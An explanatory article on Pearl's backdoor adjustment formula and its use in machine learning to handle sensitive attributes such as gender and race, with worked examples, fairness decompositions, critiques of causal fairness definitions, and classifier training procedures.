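# Backdoor adjustment for sensitive attributes in machine learning, and when it is practical

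## What does backdoor adjustment compute?

Backdoor adjustment is a formula for estimating the effect of one variable on another from observational rather than experimental data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set it out in the 1990s for scientists who could not run a randomised trial. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to stop a predictor from relying on associations that a sensitive attribute creates. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which a prediction should not improperly depend. To apply the formula in the standard way, a developer must know the attribute for every person in the training data, and often does not.

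Take a classifier that predicts a label Y from a text X that somebody has written. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, trained one to tell from a person's tweets whether that person was in New York or Los Angeles. Gender, written Z, influences how people write. If the New Yorkers in the training sample also happen to be mostly men, the classifier will learn to treat words that men use more often as evidence of New York. Gender is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that creates an association between them which is not the effect of one on the other. (Fairness researchers often write A for the attribute when its own effect is what they want to study, which is a different calculation.)

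### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The graph for the tweets has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The arrow from text to label is a convenience, since the words people tweet don't affect where they live. In this graph, text and label can be correlated through both the direct arrow and the path X ← Z → Y. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, give a medical example with the same structure. Age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are, so a simple comparison of active and inactive people mixes the benefit of exercise with the effect of age.

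Pearl's do-notation distinguishes observing a value of X from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if somebody set X to x for everyone. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the standard example of ice cream and crime. Ice-cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather, so crime is probably low on a day when sales are low. But closing every ice-cream shop would not change the crime rate.

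Intervening on X corresponds to deleting every arrow that points into X on the graph. Pearl's overview, *Causal inference in statistics*, describes the same operation using equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, and do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

### The backdoor criterion and the formula

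A backdoor path between X and Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X. In the tweet example there is only one, X ← Z → Y. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a test for whether a set of variables Z is enough to deal with all such paths. Z satisfies the backdoor criterion if:

1. no member of Z is a descendant of X, that is, a variable which X influences directly or through other variables;
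2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

The name comes from picturing these paths as entering X through the back door. It is unrelated to backdoor attacks in computer security, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a system.

Holding a variable on a path fixed usually blocks the path, meaning that it removes the association the path carries, as holding gender fixed does here. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet head to head. A path through a collider is already blocked, and conditioning on the collider, or on something it influences, opens it. For instance, two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that at least one coin came up tails can infer something about one coin from the other. Adding more variables to an adjustment is therefore not always safer. In one of the graphs in Pearl's overview,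 adjusting for a single common cause blocks one backdoor path but opens another, and blocking that one requires adjusting for a further variable.

The ban on descendants prevents adjustment from distorting the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug that changes patients' blood pressure, which in turn affects whether they recover. If nothing in the graph influences who takes the drug, there is no backdoor path and the raw comparison is correct. Adjusting for blood pressure measured at the end of the study would give a wrong answer.

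In the tweet example, gender passes both parts of the test. Writing a tweet does not change the author's gender, and holding gender fixed blocks the only backdoor path in the graph. If the graph had a second common cause, such as age, Z would have to include it as well.

When Z satisfies the criterion, Pearl's theorem gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For each value z of Z, backdoor adjustment takes the rate of Y among cases with that z and the given x. It then averages these rates, weighting each by the share of z in the whole population. Everything on the right-hand side comes from ordinary data. Epidemiologists call this weighted sum standardization.

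The proof for the three-arrow graph shows where the weight P(z) comes from. Let Pm denote probabilities after the intervention, which removes the arrow Z → X. We want Pm(y | x), which equals the sum over z of Pm(y | x, z) Pm(z | x). X and Z are independent once the arrow is removed, so Pm(z | x) = Pm(z). The intervention doesn't change how Z is determined or how Y responds to X and Z, so Pm(z) = P(z) and Pm(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting these into the sum gives the adjustment formula. If Z is gender, Pm(z) = P(z) means that the proportions of men and women are the same before and after the intervention.

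### A worked example

Let X = 1 mean that a text contains a certain word, Z = 1 that the author is a man, and Y = 1 that the author has the label. Half of the population are men. Of the men, 80% use the word; of the women, 20% do. In a population of 1,000 the figures might be these:

| Author | Word | People | With the label | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (Z = 1) | present (X = 1) | 400 | 280 | 0.7 |
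| Man (Z = 1) | absent (X = 0) | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Woman (Z = 0) | present (X = 1) | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Woman (Z = 0) | absent (X = 0) | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

Among the 500 people who use the word, 310 have the label, a rate of 0.62. Among the 500 who do not, 140 have it, a rate of 0.28. The rates differ by 0.34 overall, but by only 0.10 among men and 0.10 among women. Someone who looked only at words and labels would attribute the full 0.34 to the word.

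The observed rates are themselves weighted averages over gender. Of the people who use the word, 80% are men; of those who do not, 20% are. Backdoor adjustment keeps the four rates in the table and replaces those weights with the population share, 50%:

| | Observed: weights P(z \| x) | Adjusted: weights P(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
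| Word absent | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.10 |

This one change removes the 0.24 that gender contributed. The share of men is 0.6 higher among texts with the word than among texts without it, and the rate of the label is 0.4 higher for men than for women, whether or not they use the word. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Confounding can also hide an effect or reverse it. In a drug trial that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use as an example, 93% of men recover with the drug and 87% without it; for women the figures are 73% and 69%. The drug helps both sexes, but the pooled data make it look harmful. Weighting the rates for each sex by its share of the trial (357 men and 343 women) gives adjusted recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of about five percentage points.

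Some machine-learning papers obscure the difference between the two sets of weights by writing the adjusted sum as plain P(y | x). Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, distinguish p(y | x) from p(y | do(x)), but then put p(y | x) on the left of the adjusted sum when describing how to classify a new example. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, give Pearl's formula and, directly after it, the same sum with P(y | x) on the left. Read literally, this loose notation would mean that 0.62 equals 0.50. The equation does hold when X and Z are independent, or when Z makes no difference to Y once X is known, but in those cases there is no confounding to remove. Both papers compute the adjusted quantity, so the notation can confuse readers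 but doesn't affect the results.

### Positivity

The formula requires a rate for every combination of x and z, so every value of the features must be able to occur with every value of the confounder. This requirement is called positivity. Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), write it as P(x | z) > 0 for every z that occurs in the population.

If no woman in the example used the word, we could still compute the observed rate among people who use it, because women would have a weight of zero. But the adjusted rate would be undefined, because it gives half of its weight to women who use the word, and there would be no such women.

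Hernán and Robins also prove that the adjusted rate can be computed by counting each case 1/P(x | z) times. In the example, the 280 labelled men who use the word each count 1/0.8 times and the 30 labelled women who use it each count 1/0.2 times. That makes 350 + 150 = 500 out of 1,000, or 0.50 again. These weights grow large as positivity begins to fail. If only one woman in a hundred used the word, each of those women would count a hundred times, and the result would depend heavily on a few people.

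This is normal with real text. A vocabulary of 1,000 words, each present or absent, allows 2^1000 different texts, and hardly any of them will appear in a dataset even once, let alone once for each gender. Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026) study the general problem in *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*, and text is one of their examples of a cause with very many components. They show that when the components are discrete and their number keeps growing with the sample, near-violations of positivity are unavoidable: every combination remains possible in principle, but the probabilities have no fixed lower bound above zero. They also show that, without further assumptions about structure, accurate estimation is impossible when the number of possible values is large relative to the number of observations.

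Text classifiers handle this by assuming a structure. Logistic regression, the usual model in this literature, gives each word one coefficient and gender another, and adds them up. It can then estimate a rate for a text that no woman in the data wrote by extrapolating from the texts women did write. Kramer and colleagues do something similar for causes with many components, assuming that the components don't interact and that most of them matter little. The adjusted prediction for a given text therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions, and it will be wrong to the extent that the same words predict the label differently for men and women.

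### Why prediction researchers borrow a causal formula

Landeiro and Culotta wrote in 2016 that they did not attempt a causal interpretation, and that it would be "strange to assert" that using a term causes someone to have a label. The city labels in their tweet data came from geographic coordinates, so the text did not produce them. Ding and colleagues, who classify clinical notes from two hospital sources, also call their graph "non-causal".

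The arrow from input to label may be causal when people assign the label by examining the input. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) argue in their survey, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, that the pixels of an image cause human annotators to label it in a certain way. On that reading, do(x) means showing the annotators a different image and recording how they label it. The argument also applies to texts that people label by reading them, and would cover the notes that Ding and colleagues used, which four medical students had annotated. It does not apply to labels from other sources, such as a person's location or health record, and many of the predictions that raise concerns about sensitive attributes use labels like these.

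For those, the justification has to come from what the sum does to a prediction. The weight P(z | x) is in effect a guess at the author's gender from the text. An ordinary classifier makes this guess implicitly. If men have the label more often, a word that suggests the author is probably a man raises the score. Replacing P(z | x) with P(z) removes the guess by giving every text the same mix of men and women. When Landeiro and Culotta train a logistic regression with gender as an extra input and average over gender at prediction time, the coefficients of words that correlate with gender shrink considerably. The score can still differ between men and women on average because they use different words.

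Whether this adjustment improves predictions depends on the data the classifier is used on. Landeiro and Culotta acknowledge that ignoring the confounder does little harm to accuracy if the link between gender and label is the same in use as it was in training. They are concerned with confounding shift, a change in P(Y | Z) between training and use. They expect it to be common, partly because small training sets contain accidental correlations and partly because conditions change, as when a disease spreads to a new population or a new candidate attracts unusual voters.

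Suppose we apply the predictors from the worked example to a new population where gender no longer matters to the label, and the true rates are 0.50 with the word and 0.40 without it for both men and women. The adjusted predictions are correct, and the unadjusted ones, 0.62 and 0.28, are each off by 0.12. Suppose instead that men and women swap rates, so that women now have the label more often. The true rates become 0.38 with the word and 0.52 without it. Both predictors wrongly predict that the label is more common with the word, but the adjusted predictions are each off by 0.12 and the unadjusted ones by 0.24. In the original population, the unadjusted predictions are correct and the adjusted ones are each off by 0.12, so adjustment makes predictions worse if no shift occurs.

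The formula is also used beyond text and gender. *Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation* (2025) applies it to recommender systems, and *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) applies it to sentiment analysis that combines several media. The second paper relies on the same two facts as Pearl's proof, that intervening on the input does not change P(z) and that, once z is fixed, setting the input is equivalent to observing it.

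## Which influence of a sensitive attribute does adjustment remove, and which does it leave?

Researchers use backdoor adjustment with sensitive attributes for two purposes. Some average over the attribute to keep it out of a prediction. Others average over other variables to measure the effect of the attribute itself, such as how much being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of getting into a college. Both groups call this "adjusting", but they compute different quantities.

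### Two questions about one graph

In the tweet example, gender is a confounder, Z. The analyst wants to estimate the effect of X on Y, and averages over Z to block the path X ← Z → Y.

When gender (A) is the cause under study, the question concerns every path that leads out of A. Chiappa and Isaac use college admissions as an example. Gender may affect admission (Y) directly, along the arrow A → Y, if the college treats equally qualified men and women differently. It may also affect admission through the choice of department (D), along the path A → D → Y, if women apply more often to certain departments. Department is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. If the graph also contains a common cause C of gender and admission, C is the confounder, and the analyst averages over it.

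If there is no C, the two graphs are the same apart from the letters, and the text in the tweet example has the same position as the department in the admissions example. The arrow Z → Y, which is part of a backdoor path when we ask about the effect of the text, is therefore also the direct effect of gender. Averaging over Z removes this direct effect from the prediction. It leaves the arrow Z → X unchanged, so gender can still affect the prediction through the words people use.

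### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The standard fairness model, which Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim proposed, is a template for graphs in which the attribute is the cause. It sorts every variable other than the attribute A and the outcome Y into confounders C, which are associated with A but are not effects of it, and mediators M, which A influences. An analyst doesn't have to know how the variables within each group relate to one another, but does have to assume that there is no hidden confounding between the groups. (Papers on the model usually write X for the attribute, Z for the confounders and W for the mediators.)

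Under these assumptions ordinary data are enough to split the gap between two groups into parts. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give the following formulas for a change from group a0 to group a1:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total variation (the raw gap) | P(y \| a1) − P(y \| a0) |
| Total effect | Σ_c [P(y \| a1, c) − P(y \| a0, c)] P(c) |
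| Spurious effect | total variation − total effect |
| Direct effect | Σ_c,m [P(y \| a1, c, m) − P(y \| a0, c, m)] P(m \| a0, c) P(c) |
| Indirect effect | Σ_c,m P(y \| a0, c, m) [P(m \| a1, c) − P(m \| a0, c)] P(c) |

The total effect is the difference between the backdoor formula's results for the two groups. The direct effect compares people from the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, and weights the mediators as they occur in group a0. The indirect effect keeps the outcome rates of group a0 and changes only how often each value of the mediator occurs. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. They don't in general, but the total effect still equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from a1 to a0.

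The worked example has no confounder of gender, so its spurious effect is zero. Women are a0, men are a1, and the word is the mediator. The label rate is 0.68 for men and 0.22 for women, a raw gap of 0.46. Men's rate is 0.40 higher than women's whether or not they use the word, so the direct effect is 0.40. The proportion who use the word is 0.6 higher among men, and the word raises the label rate among women by 0.1, so the indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

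### Adjusting for a mediator changes the question

The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for anything that the cause influences, but people who study discrimination often do so deliberately because they want the direct effect. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts the best-known case, a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

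The nine-point gap measures how much less likely women who applied to Berkeley were to get in than men. Comparing applicants within departments shows whether a department treated a woman differently from a man, provided that nothing else differed between them. Neither comparison settles whether the process was fair. Chiappa and Isaac point out that a college might regard the path through department as fair with respect to its own responsibilities, while someone else regards it as unfair because society had discouraged women from applying to certain departments. If the college had cut places in the departments that women chose, the path would be unfair on any view. They add that a dataset alone may not be enough to decide whether the path is fair.

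Research on race and health faces the same difficulty with socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that analysts who treat socioeconomic position as a confounder interpret the adjusted race coefficient as the effect of race without that confounding, while those who treat it as a mediator interpret the same coefficient as a direct effect. The right interpretation may depend on when socioeconomic position was measured. A family's position when a child is born may be a confounder, but a person's income at forty partly results from how others have treated them, so it may be a mediator.

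Berarducci and colleagues unintentionally show how much can depend on the choice of confounders and mediators. They analysed the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, to find out why women were more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. In one example, they treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. The gap was about 19 percentage points, and the direct effect of gender made up about 16 of them. In another example, the confounders were native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, and the mediators were hours and occupation. The gap was then about 17 points, and 97% of it was spurious, nearly all due to relationship. The total effect of gender was half a point, and they concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

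I would not trust either result.

Gender can influence how long people stay in education, so education is at least partly a mediator. The "relationship" attribute has values such as husband and wife, which reveal a person's gender. Almost no women are husbands, so there are almost no women to compare husbands with, and the positivity requirement fails.

### How much of the gap stays in the scores

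In the worked example, 80% of men and 20% of women use the word. The unadjusted predictor scores a text 0.62 with the word and 0.28 without it, so the average score is 0.552 for men and 0.348 for women, a gap of 0.204. The adjusted scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so the averages are 0.48 for men and 0.42 for women. The remaining gap of 0.06 is the indirect effect calculated above, the 0.6 difference in word use multiplied by the 0.10 that the word still adds to the score.

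Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, arrived at the same sum from the side of fairness. Their example is a model that imitates an admissions committee. They call a decision "equal opportunity" if changing an applicant's sex, while keeping the test score the same, would not change the probability of admission. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means equal true-positive rates.) To get such a decision they fit an ordinary model f(a, x) to sex and test score, and then average over sex:

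f_eo(x) = Σ_a f(a, x) P(a)

This is backdoor adjustment with the test score as the cause and sex as the confounder, and Wang and colleagues identify it as Pearl's formula. They also prove that this predictor is the closest on average to the original model among all those that meet their criterion. In their simulation, the committee favours men. The ordinary model gives a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. The equal-opportunity predictor gives both 77%.

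Women in the simulation also get less test preparation and score lower as a result, and the equal-opportunity predictor leaves this disadvantage alone. Wang and colleagues therefore define a second predictor, which they call "affirmative action". It estimates what an applicant would have scored as a member of the other sex, in these steps:

1. Work out how far the applicant's score lies above or below the average for their own sex.
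2. Add that difference to the average for each sex in turn, which gives one hypothetical score per sex.
3. Put each hypothetical score into f_eo, and average the results using the population shares of the sexes.

The woman with 85 now gets 78% and the man 76%. The underlying criterion is counterfactual fairness, a widely used definition under which the decision must be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group and their other characteristics had changed as a result.

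In the worked example, this second kind of predictor would average the typical score for a man's text, 0.48, and the typical score for a woman's text, 0.42. Both groups would then have an average of 0.45:

| Predictor | Average for men | Average for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word and gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Uses the word only | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.204 |
| Averages over gender (backdoor adjustment) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
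| Affirmative action | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Adjustment can reduce the gap much less on real data. Wang and colleagues tested their predictors on the Adult dataset, with gender and race as the sensitive attributes, and measured the distance between different groups' distributions of decisions, where zero means no difference. The ordinary model had a distance of 15.0 and an accuracy of 78.6%, the equal-opportunity predictor 12.6 and 77.4%, and the affirmative-action predictor 1.5 and 77.1%. A model trained without the gender and race columns had a distance of 12.2 and an accuracy of 77.3%, so on this dataset the equal-opportunity predictor, which averages over the attributes, achieved about as much as deleting them.

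### Adjustment and the usual fairness metrics

Demographic parity requires equal average predictions, or equal rates of positive predictions, across groups. Backdoor adjustment does not achieve this, since the average predictions for men and women still differ by 0.06. The gap can be larger for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a developer gives a positive decision to every text that scores above 0.45. The unadjusted and adjusted predictors then both select exactly the people who use the word, 80% of men and 20% of women, so adjustment changes the scores but none of the decisions. Adjustment also fails to achieve equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. Among people who have the label, the predictor selects 82% of men (280 of 340) and 27% of women (30 of 110). When the predictor uses many words, adjustment does change which texts score highest,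 but the formula does not guarantee equal rates.

This is not a failure by the standards of Landeiro and Culotta, who brought the method into text classification. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), they write that their "overall goal is robustness, not algorithmic fairness", where robustness means accuracy under confounding shift. They also note that most work on algorithmic bias assumes that the protected attribute is known at prediction time, which it is not in their setting.

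Whether a remaining gap is a problem depends on which paths produce it. Chiappa and Isaac argue that demographic parity is the right requirement if every path from the attribute to the outcome is unfair, and that equal error rates make sense only if every path is fair. They apply this to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that makes the tool replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

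Chiappa and Isaac think both sides used the wrong test. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so race influences who gets a record of reoffending. A perfect predictor of that record would pass both tests and still reproduce the unfairness. In their graph, race affects the record both directly and through earlier arrests. Averaging over race would remove the direct influence from a prediction, but a defendant's earlier arrests would still count in full.

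Even a predictor that ignores every effect of the attribute can treat groups unequally. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, studied classifiers that detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. They used an image-editing model to change features such as facial hair and jawline, so that a person appeared to be of the other sex, and had five annotators reject poor edits. This left 230 images. They then compared ordinary training with counterfactual pairing, a method that penalises a classifier for responding differently to the original and the edited photograph:

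| Training method | Accuracy | Predictions that change with sex | Equalized-odds gap | Predictions that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 15.27% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 20.37% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 | 10.85% |

Counterfactual pairing cut the share of predictions that changed with sex by three quarters, but the test used 230 images, so the count fell from roughly 24 to 6. The equalized-odds gap, measured on the original test set, grew by about four points. On a second collection, LFW, where the task was smile detection, the share fell from 18.06% to 9.20% and the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74.

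Jung and colleagues attribute the result to hair length. It is correlated with sex in the photographs, although facial hair and jawlines do not cause it. In the standard fairness model this association is spurious, so a method that targets the effects of sex leaves it in place. The last column of the table supports this explanation: the classifier that had learned to ignore sex relied more on hair length. To address this, they trained a new classifier (last row) to give both versions of a photograph the average response of an ordinary classifier, which relies less on hair length. This reduced the gap to 13.23 and lowered accuracy by about two and a half points.

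### Choosing which paths to remove

A single sum over the attribute does not let a developer keep one indirect path and remove another. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) offers that choice for generated text. In its main example, an analyst needs invented life stories of job applicants to test an employment service. She supplies each person's sex and age, and a language model fills in education, employment and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts an effect through education. American discrimination law calls such exceptions "business necessity".

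Most steps of their method run outside the language model. The software estimates from survey data how the variables are distributed in the population, and uses a causal graph that is either taken from a repository or proposed by a second language model. The analyst chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove and which paths to exempt. The software changes the data accordingly, one variable at a time in causal order, while keeping each person's rank among comparable people. It then draws a set of values from the changed data and prompts the language model to write a story that contains them.

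The exemptions have to be consistent. If the analyst exempts employment, for example, she should also exempt education, because sex affects education, which affects employment. Otherwise the data may not be enough to identify the effects she wants to keep.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted education, a larger gap in salary remained, as intended. The four models behaved very similarly, as one would expect when the software has already fixed the values and the model only writes them up. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the models' own tendencies. The method also needs representative population data and a credible graph,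 and Okanović and colleagues warn that an expert may have to correct a graph that a language model proposes.

### Can a causal fairness rule leave everyone worse off?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that rules of this kind can harm the groups they are meant to protect. They consider college admissions decision-makers who all want more students to graduate and differ only in how much they value admitting more students from a disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another policy with the same number of places that all of the decision-makers would prefer.

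In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best policy satisfying each definition of fairness produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than a policy without that constraint. Counterfactual fairness did worst. Only lotteries satisfied it, admitting every applicant with the same probability regardless of test score or race.

Under counterfactual fairness, the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average chance of all the applicants she might have been if her race had been different. That average can equal the maximum only if all of those applicants have the maximum chance. If she might have had any test score, then every applicant of the other race must have the maximum chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant of the other race, shows that every applicant of her own race must have it too.

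The lottery result depends on that last condition. According to Nilforoshan and colleagues, the result no longer holds when a change of race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because a college can then satisfy the rule by setting a different threshold for each group. The affirmative-action predictor of Wang and colleagues relies on such a uniform shift when it adds the difference between group averages to an applicant's score. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform shifts to be rare in practice.

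The argument is weaker against backdoor adjustment, because adjustment removes only the direct effect. A rule without a direct effect has to treat two applicants with the same score alike, but it can still prefer high scores to low ones. The theorem also does not cover people who think it wrong in itself to hold different groups to different thresholds, as the best policies in this setting generally do. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

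They still recommend using causal reasoning in fairness work to predict the consequences of a policy. They also recommend stating a preference for diversity openly as one of the goals, although they concede that estimating those consequences and finding out what people prefer are both hard.

### Are race and sex causes?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object more fundamentally to treating sex as a variable with separate effects. To calculate the direct effect of sex on admission, an analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the choice of department fixed. This requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal mechanism in a graph without changing the others.

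Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the problem with an analogy. We can easily imagine one Catholic who never goes to Mass. But if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and we would have no reason to expect it to have the same effects. Going to Mass is part of being Catholic, so it is not an effect of being Catholic. They think sex as a social status works the same way: the fact that fewer women apply to study mathematics is part of what being a woman means in our society. Pearl has replied to similar criticism that a model can represent an intervention even if it is not physically possible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty is conceptual, like that of asking how water would behave with one hydrogen atom missing, when it would no longer be water.

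The objection mainly concerns studies in which the attribute is the cause. When gender is a confounder, the formula intervenes on the text, not on gender, and a developer who only wants a robust classifier need not claim that gender causes anything. But a developer who defends the remaining gap of 0.06 by saying it comes from people's words and not their gender assumes that the two can be separated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that some ways of writing are part of what gender is.

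One reply is to study how people perceive an attribute. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that researchers have described cases such as job applications and fictitious patients as well-defined interventions, but that some authors still find the meaning of discrimination ambiguous in them. The approach is also narrow, because it can show how an employer reacts to a name but not how race affected the applicant's schooling.

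Epidemiologists have looked for a causal reading that does not involve changing anyone's race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) write in *Rejoinder* that their earlier article on race in regression analyses was meant to find such a reading and to show that the meaning of the race coefficient depends on whether the analyst controls for socioeconomic status in early life or later in life. For instance, an analyst can ask how much of a health gap would remain if Black and white children grew up in equally wealthy families. The intervention is then on wealth, which a government can change.

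Marcellesi (2013) argues in *Is race a cause?* that the usual case against treating race as a cause relies on two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, give the most direct answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They accept that society constructs race out of other things, such as names, appearance and education, but deny that this prevents race from being a cause. Their analogy is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red, and nobody can change the redness without changing the shade. In their account, race is likewise a high-level description of more specific features. Changing a person's race means changing some of those features,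 and race causes worse treatment if that change leads to worse treatment.

This lets analysts keep the causal vocabulary, but they still have to decide which features make up race and which are only associated with it. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is partly a moral judgement, and that it can change the conclusion about whether discrimination has occurred.

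## How is a classifier trained and used with backdoor adjustment?

The method Landeiro and Culotta introduced in 2016 adds only a little code to an ordinary text classifier. It requires the sensitive attribute of everyone in the training data, but not of the people whose labels it predicts.

### Training and prediction

In the tweet data, each person has a city, a gender and a list of ones and zeros showing which words appear in their tweets. Training takes three steps:

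1. Append two numbers to each list, one for each gender. For a man, the first is v and the second is 0; for a woman, the first is 0 and the second is v. The setting v is 1 by default.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the city from the words and these two group features together. This gives P(y | x, z). Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by charging for the sum of their squares.
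3. Count the share of men and women in the training data. This gives P(z).

To classify a new text, the developer runs the classifier once with the group features set for a man and once with them set for a woman, then averages the two probabilities, weighted by the shares P(z). For a text that contains the word in the worked example, the two runs give 0.7 and 0.3, and the prediction is 0.50. The prediction doesn't use the author's real gender, so nobody has to ask for it or guess it.

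Deleting gender before training would not have the same effect, because the classifier would then learn the observed rate of 0.62.

The method also works with other classifiers. Ding and colleagues replaced the list of words with 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a neural network that produces similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings. They appended group features for their two hospital sources in the same way.

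Backdoor adjustment requires one extra pass through the classifier for each value of the attribute beyond the first. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) reports that, for a binary attribute, this adds one or two milliseconds per 100 predictions for logistic regression and under ten for larger models built from many decision trees. A neural network can avoid the extra passes if it takes only the other features as input and has a separate output for each value of the attribute, as in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022). A single pass then produces every group's prediction, and the average of these predictions is exact.

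### Which weights to use in the average

Lindholm and colleagues use the same procedure in insurance, where actuaries call the result a discrimination-free price. They consider the population shares the most natural weights but allow others, for instance to make prices match claims on average.

Average adjusted predictions can differ from average outcomes when the effect of gender depends on the other features. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers are men, and that 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive sports cars. A sports car costs the insurer 1,000 a year in claims if the driver is a man and 400 if the driver is a woman, and a family car costs 300 either way. Claims average 590 per customer. The adjusted prices weight men and women equally, so they are 700 for a sports car and 300 for a family car, which average 500 per customer. Giving men a weight of 80% would close the gap,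 but men are 80% of sports-car drivers, so this would give the same prices as ignoring gender.

Arévalo and Oliva's method applies to any trained classifier that takes a binary attribute as an input. It gives each group a weight of one half, whatever its size, so it matches backdoor adjustment only if the groups are equally large. If 90% of the population in the worked example were men, backdoor adjustment would give a prediction of 0.66 for a text with the word, while their method would still give 0.50.

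They prove that the averaged predictions are independent of the attribute if the other features are unrelated to it. They also state that the equalized-odds gap is at most half the average change in the original prediction when the attribute is switched. This bound can't hold in general. It would be zero for a classifier that ignores the attribute, but such a classifier can still have different error rates for men and women because they use different words.

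### How strongly to adjust

Two extra features make a large difference even alongside the thousands of words people use in their tweets. Landeiro and Culotta explain this by undertraining, a side effect of the penalty on weights. When one feature predicts the label well, the penalty reduces the weights of weaker features that carry the same information. In their example, a self-driving system relied on a prominent ditch beside the road during training and performed poorly where there was no ditch. Backdoor adjustment deliberately uses this effect. The group features account for the difference between men and women, so the weights of words that mainly indicate gender shrink.

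The setting v controls how heavily regularization penalizes the group features for capturing a group effect. A feature of size v with weight w adds vw to the log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its evidence. Adding a given amount g requires a weight of g/v, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that weight, g²/v². Raising v from 1 to 10 therefore makes the penalty for the same group effect a hundred times smaller.

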